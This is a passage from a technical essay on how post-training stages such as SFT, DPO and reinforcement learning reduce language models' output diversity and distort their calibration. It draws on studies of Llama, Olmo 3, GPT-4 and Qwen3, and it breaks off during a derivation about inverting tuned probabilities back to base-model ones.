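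Requests for randomness make a cleaner test because the right distribution is known. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They compared the base model with Meta's own tuned version and with three checkpoints from Tulu 3, an open training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. On a chi-squared measure, the tuned models were at least about ten times further from uniform than the base model. They answered 7 most often, a number people also overuse. The base model also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have magnified a bias already in the training text.

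When the prompt asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models looked much better. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu checkpoints were closer to uniform than the base model, largely because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and only one set in 650 contains none. Yet every tuned model most often gave sequences with no repeats, while the base model's sequences most often had three.

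West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The opponent could see the model's token probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The model therefore lost exactly when it played that move, so its loss rate estimates the average probability of its most likely move. The games are more useful here than most studies of variety because they measure token probabilities and not just text.

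| Loss rate (%) | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 33.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Base model | 47.9 | 49.4 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Tulu after SFT | 51.4 | 47.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 |
| Tulu after DPO | 58.1 | 55.2 | 75.0 | 65.1 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | 61.4 | 55.9 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| Meta's tuned version | 57.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 69.0 |

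In hide-and-seek, SFT added 22 to 26 points to the probability of the favourite hiding place, DPO another 16 to 18, and reinforcement learning only 2 or 3. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT did much less harm, and at the larger size it did none. Tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. (In a small contest judged by people, the base models wrote the most original poems, while the tuned models' poems were more pleasant.)

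### Entropy during training

These comparisons look at finished checkpoints. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) tracked Pythia 2.8B, a small open model already trained by SFT, during reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model scoring its answers. Tomihari measured the entropy of the first token of the answer. The model predicts that token from the prompt alone, so differences in earlier answer text can't affect the comparison between checkpoints. The entropy fell with every pass through the data, and sampled answers also became less varied in meaning and style.

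When Tomihari split the training data by reward and trained for one pass, entropy averaged 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. Entropy varied widely between prompts (standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.28), but the difference is consistent with his view that the model mainly becomes more confident where it earns high rewards. He suggests that the effect can spread to unrelated prompts because the network's internal representations of different prompts are quite similar (their average cosine similarity was 0.61, where 1 means the same direction). If these representations are all at least slightly aligned, one component of each training update boosts the rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the prompt. Another component can counteract this, so the effect is only a tendency.

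SFT can reduce entropy just as drastically. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a model with moderate SFT on mathematics had a token entropy of 0.184, while a version trained until it had almost memorized its examples had 0.024. The second model's first-attempt accuracy was only slightly higher, at 15.8% against 15.2%. But SFT can also increase variety. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared 7-billion-parameter models on 60 competition mathematics problems and found that, relative to the base model, SFT increased the number of ways a solution branched from token to token, while reinforcement learning made the model more constrained. The effect of a training stage therefore seems to depend heavily on what data it used and how long it ran.

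### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The most detailed study of where variety goes is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the checkpoint from every stage. The 13 checkpoints are one base model and three lines of training that descend from it:

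- The Think line (three checkpoints) learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- The Instruct line (three checkpoints) answers directly. Its SFT starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and uses about 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources. It then goes through the same two further stages.
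- The RL-Zero line (six checkpoints) applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. They removed the Think models' written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

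The main measure turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and takes the average cosine distance between pairs, so identical answers score 0. The Vendi score uses the same vectors to estimate how many distinct answers there are among the 16, from 1 to 16. A third measure counts distinct sequences of words, with a correction for length. The fourth uses a classifier to check whether answers imply or contradict each other.

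| Change in variety of meaning, in % of the base model's | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93 |

SFT accounts for the largest loss in both of the lines that use it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the data, since two similar teachers give a student model a narrow range of answers to imitate. DPO then removes little from the Think line because little is left. This explanation is plausible, but the lines differ in more than their data. The Instruct line's SFT began from a checkpoint with 38% of the base model's variety and raised it to 62%. The −38 in the table is therefore the net result of a large loss in the first round of SFT and a partial recovery in the second. No version of the Instruct line started from the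 base model, so the experiment can't show how much variety its broader data alone would have removed.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models hadn't learned much, and a model that training has barely changed will naturally keep its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on its first attempt and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, while the final Think model reached 93%. The RL-Zero models' stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, as one would expect without a reward for stories. Better evidence comes from one RL-Zero model that was trained for longer on code. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from the base model's 2% to 67%, yet its answers there were more varied than the base model's.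 These rewards also came from automatic checks, which, as the previous section explained, can leave the relative odds of correct answers unchanged, whereas rewards based on people's preferences may not.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct line's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, both lines ended with 22% of the base model's variety.

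Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering reduced the variety of the Think models' answers. They suppressed the reasoning and report that variety did not recover on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where the distance between answers doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, beating reference summaries 13% of the time instead of 38%, so much of the recovered variety may have come from mistakes.

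### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers

Answers become less varied when a model stops making mistakes, which is a harmless way to lose variety. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on tasks with checkable answers both over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the average distance over all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By this comparison, about 70% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors.

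The paper's summary puts the share of narrowing that occurs among correct answers at 57–64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit), 38% for MBPP (short Python programs) and under 10% for HumanEval. These figures are rough. The paper's detailed results for MBPP imply about 65% for the final Think model. The HumanEval figure has another problem, because the distance between correct answers can be measured only where a model got at least two right. In 16 attempts, the base model solved 14% of the 164 problems at least once, so its distance is measured on at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones with little room for different solutions. This would make the narrowing among correct programs look smaller than it was.

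Removing errors mostly helps someone trying to read a model's beliefs. For 95% of GSM8K problems, the base model's 16 attempts included a right answer, and for 80% the most frequent answer was right. The base model largely had the knowledge, and tuning made its answers reliable, as in the earlier example of a model that learns the capital of Australia. But the spread of the base model's answers was also a rough measure of its doubt, because it may well get a problem wrong when its 16 attempts disagree. For the Think model, taking the most frequent of 16 answers improved accuracy by only 0.4 points, which suggests that it tends to repeat its remaining mistakes, and that agreement among its samples is therefore a weak sign that an answer is right.

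When a model narrows its range of correct answers to a problem with only one numerical solution, it loses variety in methods and wording, but its credence in the solution may be unaffected. If many answers are acceptable, as with naming a pet, a forecast of text consists of the odds of each one, and samples from a collapsed model no longer show those odds.

Answers can also narrow without becoming more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, the final Think model kept only 21% of the base model's variety. By the paper's scoring, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, and the share of questions with at least one right answer among 16 fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Better knowledge can't explain this loss of variety, because true answers that appeared in the base model's samples were no longer appearing.

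### Some models vary too much

All these studies use the base model as the standard, but a base model can itself be more varied than the people it imitates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with human data instead. It uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. If the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, its collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that answers heads 99% of the time has R = 1.69, which is mode collapse, and a model that answers heads 50% of the time has R = 0.86, which is too much variety.

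They asked four small tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen, to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. They read the token probabilities of the answer options directly. Three of the models had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers had roughly a third to two-thirds of the variety of human answers. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. On programming problems, where R compares the structure of programs rather than their exact text, the two Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and the two Qwen models were more varied, with R ranging from 0.74 to 1.64.

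The programming result is weaker evidence of excess variety than it seems. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so some of the excess may have been bugs. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that every tuned model must have collapsed. Skobelev and colleagues also derive an exact formula for why a fitted model can err in either direction:

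average R = 1 + (V + ‖e‖² + 2 p·e)/C.

Here p is the target distribution, C is its collision probability, e is the model's average error on each answer over many training runs, and V is the variance between runs. V and ‖e‖² (the sum of the squared errors) can't be negative, so they can only move R towards collapse. The last term, 2 p·e, is negative if the model underrates common answers. A model that always gives heads and tails 50% each has errors of −0.2 and +0.2 and no variance. Its ‖e‖² is 0.08 and its 2 p·e is −0.16, so R = 1 + (0.08 − 0.16)/0.58, or 0.86 as before.

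Further SFT on human answers corrected the errors in both directions. After about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had a median R within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could make the errors worse. For example, Qwen3.5-2B's R rose to 2.22 on one survey before coming back down. These results show that a collapsed model can learn a spread-out distribution again, but because it learned from new data, they are not evidence that the base model's old probabilities were still recoverable.

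A collision ratio of 1 doesn't mean a forecast is correct either, because collision probability, like entropy, is the same for a 70/30 forecast and a 30/70 one. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to the target in KL divergence must have nearly the right amount of variety, but a model with the right amount of variety need not be close to the target.

### What sampled text reveals about probabilities

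Wording can even become more varied while meaning becomes less so. In stories written by the final Think model, the measure of distinct wording rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to 2.6. A judge model preferred these stories to the base model's 97% of the time. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) similarly warns that its own measure, which is based on overlapping word pairs in correct solutions, does not directly count different lines of reasoning.

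Measures of meaning can also miss disagreement. "Heads is more likely" and "tails is more likely" share a subject and almost all their words, so their vectors may be close together even though one denies the other. The final Think model's answers on contested values had only 22% of the base model's variety, but the classifier found that they contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects a real range of views or incoherence. Either way, the distance between answers would be a poor guide to how the model divides its probability between yes and no.

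Sampling settings also hide part of the distribution. In a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.6 turns odds of 5.9 to 1 into 19 to 1, or 95% against 5%, and a top-p of 0.95 then discards the less likely token. Under these settings, which the Olmo study used, a token with less than about a 15% chance in a two-way choice never appears, however many samples one draws. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's variety was only about 11% lower at these settings than at its recommended ones, so the settings can't account for a 62% loss. But samples from a tuned model that gave "tails" a 10% chance would look the same as samples from one that gave it a one-in-a-billion chance, even though the difference matters greatly for behavioural extraction.

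*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the variety of a model's token predictions from the variety of the text it generates, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. The two kinds of variety can differ because many uncertain choices of wording can lead to the same conclusion, and one fairly confident choice near the start can determine everything that follows.

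Text may also vary less after tuning because each answer now includes the model's uncertainty. A base model that gives a coin toss a 70% chance of heads produces "heads" in about 70% of samples and "tails" in the rest. A tuned model that answers "probably heads, about 70%" every time gives the same forecast with no variety between samples.

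## Are a tuned model's token probabilities still calibrated?

Token probabilities cover every possible answer, even those that never appear in a tuned model's samples. When a base model gives answers a 70% probability, they may well be correct 70% of the time, but it doesn't follow that a tuned model's probabilities also match its accuracy.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI tested the base model and the post-trained model on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each model, it grouped the answer options A, B, C and D by the log probability the model gave them, then plotted the share of correct options in each group. Probability matched accuracy almost perfectly for the base model, but much less closely for the post-trained model. OpenAI describes the damage to calibration as significant.

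These plots count every option, including the ones the model didn't choose. Three of the four options in each question are wrong, so the plots also test small probabilities. If the model is calibrated, one in ten of the options it gives 10% should be correct. Including these options makes the plots more informative for behavioural extraction than a test of the most probable answer alone.

Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change. On the multiple-choice parts of the other exams OpenAI tried, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. If the same was true on the MMLU subset, post-training changed the probabilities without changing most of the answers.

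The report omits the size of the subset, how OpenAI chose it and how they prompted the two models. It also doesn't test the stages of post-training separately, so the plots can't show whether SFT, RLHF or something else made calibration worse.

The loss of calibration may also have varied by subject. At least, the released GPT-4 was not badly overconfident on medical questions. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested it on about 2,500 official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. They used the probability of the chosen answer letter as the model's confidence, after adding the same large constant to the score of every valid letter. This suppresses all other tokens but leaves the odds between the letters unchanged. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. At a similar confidence,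 its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. GPT-3.5's overall accuracy was between 49% and 59%, depending on the exam and the prompt, so its near-certain answers were hardly more reliable than its answers in general.

The three-point gap at 0.96 is small, but it describes only one part of the curve and only the answers the model chose. Nori and colleagues also tested the base model and found it 3 to 5 points more accurate than the released one. They did not report the base model's calibration, so the study doesn't show how much calibration GPT-4 lost on medical questions. They suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but OpenAI may also have tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently.

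### Calibration over meanings

In a multiple-choice question, one token contains the whole answer, but in free text a model's probability for Paris is spread over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token shows the total. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define calibration over meanings. They draw 50 answers to a question at temperature 1, group the answers that mean the same thing (using a second language model, or by matching the final answer in mathematics), and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated if, over all questions with a confidence of 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

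Nobody trains a base model to do this. The reason to expect it anyway, which the first section gave in outline, is that a miscalibrated model could lower its log loss with a simple change. The algebra is short. Take a set of questions on which the largest group has probability c and is right with frequency a. Multiply the probability of every wording in that group by eᵗ, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average log loss changes by

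ln(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t.

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a, so unless c equals a, a small step in one direction or the other lowers the loss. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the best t is −0.44, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. The choice of wording doesn't affect this result because every wording in the group is scaled by the same factor, so a loss defined on tokens can push the model to calibrate its confidence in meanings.

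The network has to make this change one token at a time, so the argument applies only if the network can predict its own answer in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a network that can do this needs only a small extra circuit to make the change. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for a base model that answers directly. It doesn't predict this for a model trained by DPO or reinforcement learning, whose objective is not a proper scoring rule, or for a model that reasons first and can't predict its own conclusion in advance.

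They checked these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and two sets each of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. They also trained a small add-on to predict a base model's spread of answers from the question alone. As predicted, calibration was good where the add-on learned this easily and poor where it did not.

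Base models were badly underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a small plurality of samples gave it, so its share of the samples understated how likely it was to be right. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school arithmetic of GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder problems. Tuning therefore often leads to overconfidence, but not always.

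### Which stage does the damage?

The GPT-4 plots don't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training, but Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one after SFT on instructions and one after SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated over meanings, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated.

This is what the theory suggests, since SFT uses log loss and DPO does not. The comparison covers only one model lineage and one recipe, and it does not vary β, so it can't show how the damage depends on the strength of tuning. A model can lose variety without losing calibration if its remaining answers are right as often as their share of the samples implies, so this result does not contradict the Olmo 3 measurements in the previous section, where SFT removed most of the variety. The results may also differ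 because the Mistral and Olmo models learned from quite different examples.

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, find the same contrast between SFT and DPO and trace it to the form of the DPO loss. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss depends only on

β { ln[p(y₁)/b(y₁)] − ln[p(y₂)/b(y₂)] },

where p is the tuned probability and b the probability before DPO. Suppose that the two answers start at 0.4 and 0.2 and that training moves them to 0.04 and 0.02. The two logarithms fall by the same amount, so the loss on this pair does not change. The missing 0.54 has gone to other answers, and the pair contains no information about which ones should receive it.

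This is consistent with the exact optimum derived earlier, which fixes the probability of every answer only if comparisons connect all the possible answers. Real preference data cover a handful of answers per prompt, and the loss leaves the rest of the distribution free to drift. DPO therefore can't be relied on to preserve calibration, but this doesn't by itself explain why the drift should be towards overconfidence. The better explanation for that is still that small reward gaps become large odds when β is small.

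### Qwen3, an apparent exception

A large comparison seems to contradict all this. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models, including base and post-trained versions of the Qwen3 models, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They measured confidence from token probabilities, from a number the model states, and from the hedging words in its answer. They report that post-training consistently lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all three measures.

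Their detailed results do not support this for token probabilities. In each cell of the table below, the first number is for the base model and the second is for the tuned model.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy (%) | ECE of token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.5 → 24.8 | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.575 → 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 37.4 → 39.9 | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.560 → 0.616 |
| 4B | 52.6 → 52.9 | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.573 → 0.654 |
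| 8B | 55.6 → 58.7 | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.565 → 0.572 |
| 14B | 59.3 → 63.2 | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.595 → 0.700 |
| 30B | 60.4 → 66.2 | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.558 → 0.733 |

The calibration error rose in all six pairs, while AUROC rose in five. Only the stated number, which a later section covers, became better calibrated in every pair. Much of the conflict with the GPT-4 and Mistral results therefore comes from the paper's summary, not its measurements.

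The 4B model gives the clearest comparison because its accuracy stayed at 53% after tuning. If a model is overconfident in every confidence group, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, tuning raised the 4B model's average confidence from about 0.85 to 0.95.

Tao and colleagues measured confidence in an unusual way, so their result may not be a third confirmation. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, including a short explanation and some fixed formatting, rather than the probability of the answer letter alone. Suppose a response has 60 tokens, and 59 of them have a probability of 0.98. The mean is 0.980 if the answer letter has a probability of 0.99, and 0.969 if it has a probability of only 0.5. The answer letter barely affects the measure, which mainly reflects how predictable the wording is. Tuned models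 tend to write predictable text, so their ECE on this measure could rise even if their confidence in the answers had not changed.

The comparison may also be between different sets of questions, because Tao and colleagues discarded responses in the wrong format. These made up about 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 out of 12,000 for the smallest tuned model. A base model has had no training in following instructions, so it may well get the format wrong on different questions than its tuned version does.

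The GPT-4 plots use the probability of a letter, the Mistral comparison uses the share of samples that agree, and the Qwen3 comparison uses an average over a whole text. In all three, the error was larger after preference tuning. But no one has applied the three measures to the same pair of models, so there is no sound way to compare the sizes of the effects.

### Reasoning moves the doubt out of the answer token

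Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (January 2026), examined how this affects the decision token, the token that states the final answer. They trained three Qwen3 models on two tasks, answering commonsense questions and deciding whether a message was safe, with 500 examples for each task. The SFT versions learned to give the correct label directly. The reinforcement learning versions reasoned first and received a reward of 1 if the label was right, with no KL penalty. The starting models had apparently already been instruction-tuned, so they were not base models in the sense used here.

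| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, 1.7B (%) | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B (%) | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5 | 0.299 | 80.5 | 0.168 |
| After SFT | 68.6 | 0.074 | 81.3 | 0.060 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 0.244 | 83.8 | 0.148 |

Reinforcement learning seems to have improved calibration slightly, but only because accuracy rose. The 1.7B model's accuracy and ECE add up to about 97% before training and 98% after, which suggests that its average confidence barely changed. Restoring a KL penalty with β = 0.05 lowered the ECE only from 0.244 to 0.231. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, so it does little to improve calibration if the model was already overconfident.

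SFT, in contrast, made an overconfident model much better calibrated, so "post-training" is too broad a term for this question. SFT on correct labels is ordinary classification with a proper loss. It has little in common with DPO on people's preferences, except that both come after pre-training.

To find out why reinforcement learning had not produced better-calibrated behaviour, Yaldiz and colleagues then drew 64 responses per question from each starting model. In 95% to almost 100% of the responses, depending on the model and the task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. There were therefore almost no examples of appropriate doubt for training to reinforce.

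Yaldiz and colleagues tested what the decision token responds to by swapping the model's reasoning. They took a question that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question in the same dataset, which had led to a different label. The model's decision switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. If that probability reflected the evidence, it should have been lower, because the inserted reasoning was about another question. They conclude that the decision token only extracts a conclusion that the reasoning has already reached. Its probability measures how clearly the text points to a label, not how likely the label is to be correct.

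The experiment is convincing about the main mechanism, although it covers only one family of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The claim that the decision token carries no information about uncertainty is slightly too strong. On the two message-safety datasets, the token's probability after reinforcement learning had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.79, so even small differences, such as between 0.99 and 0.9999, were still somewhat predictive of whether the decision was correct.

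A little probability theory shows where the rest of the doubt has gone. Write r for a piece of reasoning. The model's overall probability of answering "heads" is

P(heads) = Σ P(r) × P(heads | r),

where the sum runs over everything it might have written before answering. Suppose that it reasons its way to "heads" seven times in ten and to "tails" otherwise, and that it then states its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The decision token shows 0.99 in every sample. The overall probability of "heads" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.696. Nearly all the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model happens to follow, and a reading taken at the end of one of them can't detect it.

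One remedy is to sample the reasoning several times and count how often each conclusion appears, as in calibration over meanings. Tao and colleagues did something similar with tuned Qwen3 models of seven sizes. They measured confidence as the share of ten further responses that agreed with the original answer. At every size, this measure had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than their average of token probabilities. For the 32B model, the ECE was 0.08 instead of 0.15 and the AUROC 0.82 instead of 0.69. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a probability. If the true value is 70%, the standard error is 14 points with ten samples and still 6 points with fifty.

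Counting conclusions also measures something slightly different from a credence. It estimates what the model will conclude next time. Base models that reasoned were underconfident by this measure, because their many failed attempts lowered the share of the correct majority answer. The final Olmo Think model was overconfident, because its attempts tended to agree even when they were wrong. The count therefore needs to be checked against known answers before it can be read as the probability that a conclusion is right.

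Another remedy is to have the model answer without reasoning and read the probability of its answer token directly. In the CommonsenseQA experiment, the SFT models had an ECE of 0.06 to 0.09 when used this way, but they were 2 to 5 points less accurate than the models that reasoned.

The token probabilities in the reasoning text may also be usable. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of the average token probability was 0.65 in ordinary mode and 0.81 in reasoning mode. If the average covers the reasoning, as the definition suggests, low-probability tokens there may have helped identify wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than the swap experiment, because reasoning mode also raised accuracy from 53% to 77% and so changed which answers were wrong.

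### Overconfident models can still rank their answers

A miscalibrated model may still be less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. If it is right half the time, its ECE is a very poor 0.45, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. A user who knew to set a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 could accept every right answer and reject every wrong one.

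Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two wordings of the prompt. The models answered without reasoning first, and the probability each assigned to its chosen letter was taken as its confidence. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. For the ten most accurate, though, confidence predicted correctness better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording. For the other four, it did so in only 20 of 40.

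| Chat model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 0.855 |

More accurate models generally ranked their answers better, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models, although SOLAR was an exception. Accuracy had no clear relation to calibration error; the correlation was −0.21, which could easily be due to chance. Plaut and colleagues infer that, with current tuning methods, better models will rank their answers better but won't be better calibrated. They also conclude that tuning distorts a model's information about uncertainty but does not erase it.

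The part about distortion requires comparing tuned models with base models, but none of their 14 models was a base model. They rely on earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues for the claim that base models are well calibrated. Without a base model's score, an AUROC of 0.82 after tuning could be a fall from 0.90 or a rise from 0.75. The Qwen3 pairs above do include base models, and there the ranking mostly improved after tuning, though on a measure that gives little information about the answer itself.

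Reinforcement learning can also worsen ranking, as experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues show. On the two message-safety datasets, it lowered the 1.7B model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.57 and from 0.69 to 0.56, close to chance. The 4B model improved on one dataset and got worse on the other, while the 8B model improved on both. With only three models, it is hard to say whether size protects the ranking, but the pattern agrees with the one Plaut and colleagues found.

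A surviving rank order can be used to decide when not to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention scores 0. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 67% for c = 2. A calibrated model could apply this rule directly. For an overconfident model, someone first has to find the stated confidence that corresponds to a true 50% or 67% chance, which might be 0.97. Plaut and colleagues chose the cutoff using only 20 questions with known answers, and scores improved substantially for both penalties.

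Recovering a forecast takes more data than placing a rough cutoff, which can be done with twenty questions. If the model gets 14 of those 20 right, the standard error of that 70% is about 10 percentage points, and converting stated confidence into actual accuracy requires such an estimate at every confidence level. The questions must also resemble the ones of interest. A scale fitted on exam questions may be wrong for elections, and the rank order alone would not reveal the error.

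These tests also rank answers across questions. A high AUROC shows that the model's most probable answers tend to be correct more often when their probability is higher. It does not show how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options, which a reader would need to know to recover the whole distribution.

The ratio formula from the second section shows how preference tuning could change even the order of a model's confidences across questions. Tuning multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward gap/β). If the gap were the same for every two-option question, the odds would all grow by the same factor and keep their order, but real gaps differ. Suppose the base model gives its favourite answer 90% on one question, with a reward gap of 0.05, and 60% on another, with a gap of 0.3. At β = 0.1, the first rises to 94% and the second to 97%. The model is now more confident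 in the answer it originally doubted more, and rescaling the confidences cannot restore their original order. Undoing the change requires knowing the reward for each answer.

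## Can the original probabilities be computed back from the tuned ones?

Anyone who knows the reward for each answer can undo the tuning with one line of algebra. The optimum multiplies each base probability b(y) by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Reversing these steps gives

b(y) ∝ p\*(y) exp(−r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Only the gaps between rewards matter, so in the pet example we can measure them from "dog". At β = 0.1, "cat" has 0.1 less reward and needs a correction of exp(0.1/0.1). "Rabbit" has 0.5 less and needs exp(0.5/0.1).

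| | Tuned probability | Correction | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.8438 | 1 | 0.844 | 0.6 |
| "Cat" | 0.1552 | 2.718 | 0.422 | 0.3 |
| "Rabbit" | 0.00095 | 148.4 | 0.141 | 0.1 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats this kind of tuning as an update of beliefs, in which the base model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence and the tuned model is the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) identifies the evidence as the factor exp(r(y)/β). Inverting the formula therefore means working out a prior from a posterior. A doctor who is 84% sure of a diagnosis after a test may have been 60% sure before it, but we can only calculate that if we know how informative the test was.

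When β is small, a small error in the reward causes a large error in the recovered probabilities. Suppose we estimate the reward for "cat" as 0.85 instead of 0.90. At β = 0.1, the recovered odds of "dog" against "cat" are 1.2 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. At β = 0.02, the same error makes "cat" look six times as likely as "dog".

The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. In the runs by GX-Chen and colleagues that collapsed onto one of two equally rewarded numbers, the inversion would make no correction, so the collapse would wrongly appear to come from the base model. Even a perfect inversion only recovers the model against which the developer measured the KL penalty. That is usually the SFT model, which in Olmo 3 had already lost most of the variety.

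### Many base models fit the same tuned model

Outsiders rarely know the rewards. Without them, the tuned probabilities are compatible with any base model at all, provided that it gives every answer some probability. The proof is short. Let p be the tuned distribution and q any candidate for the base model. Define the reward

r(y) = β ln[p(y)/q(y)].

The optimum for this base model and reward is proportional to q(y) exp(r(y)/β) = q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = p(y). These values already add up to 1, so the optimum is p, whatever q was.

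The table gives four combinations of original probabilities and rewards for the pet example at β = 0.1, all of which lead to exactly the same tuned model. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the tuned model, so "dog" is given a reward of 1 in every row.

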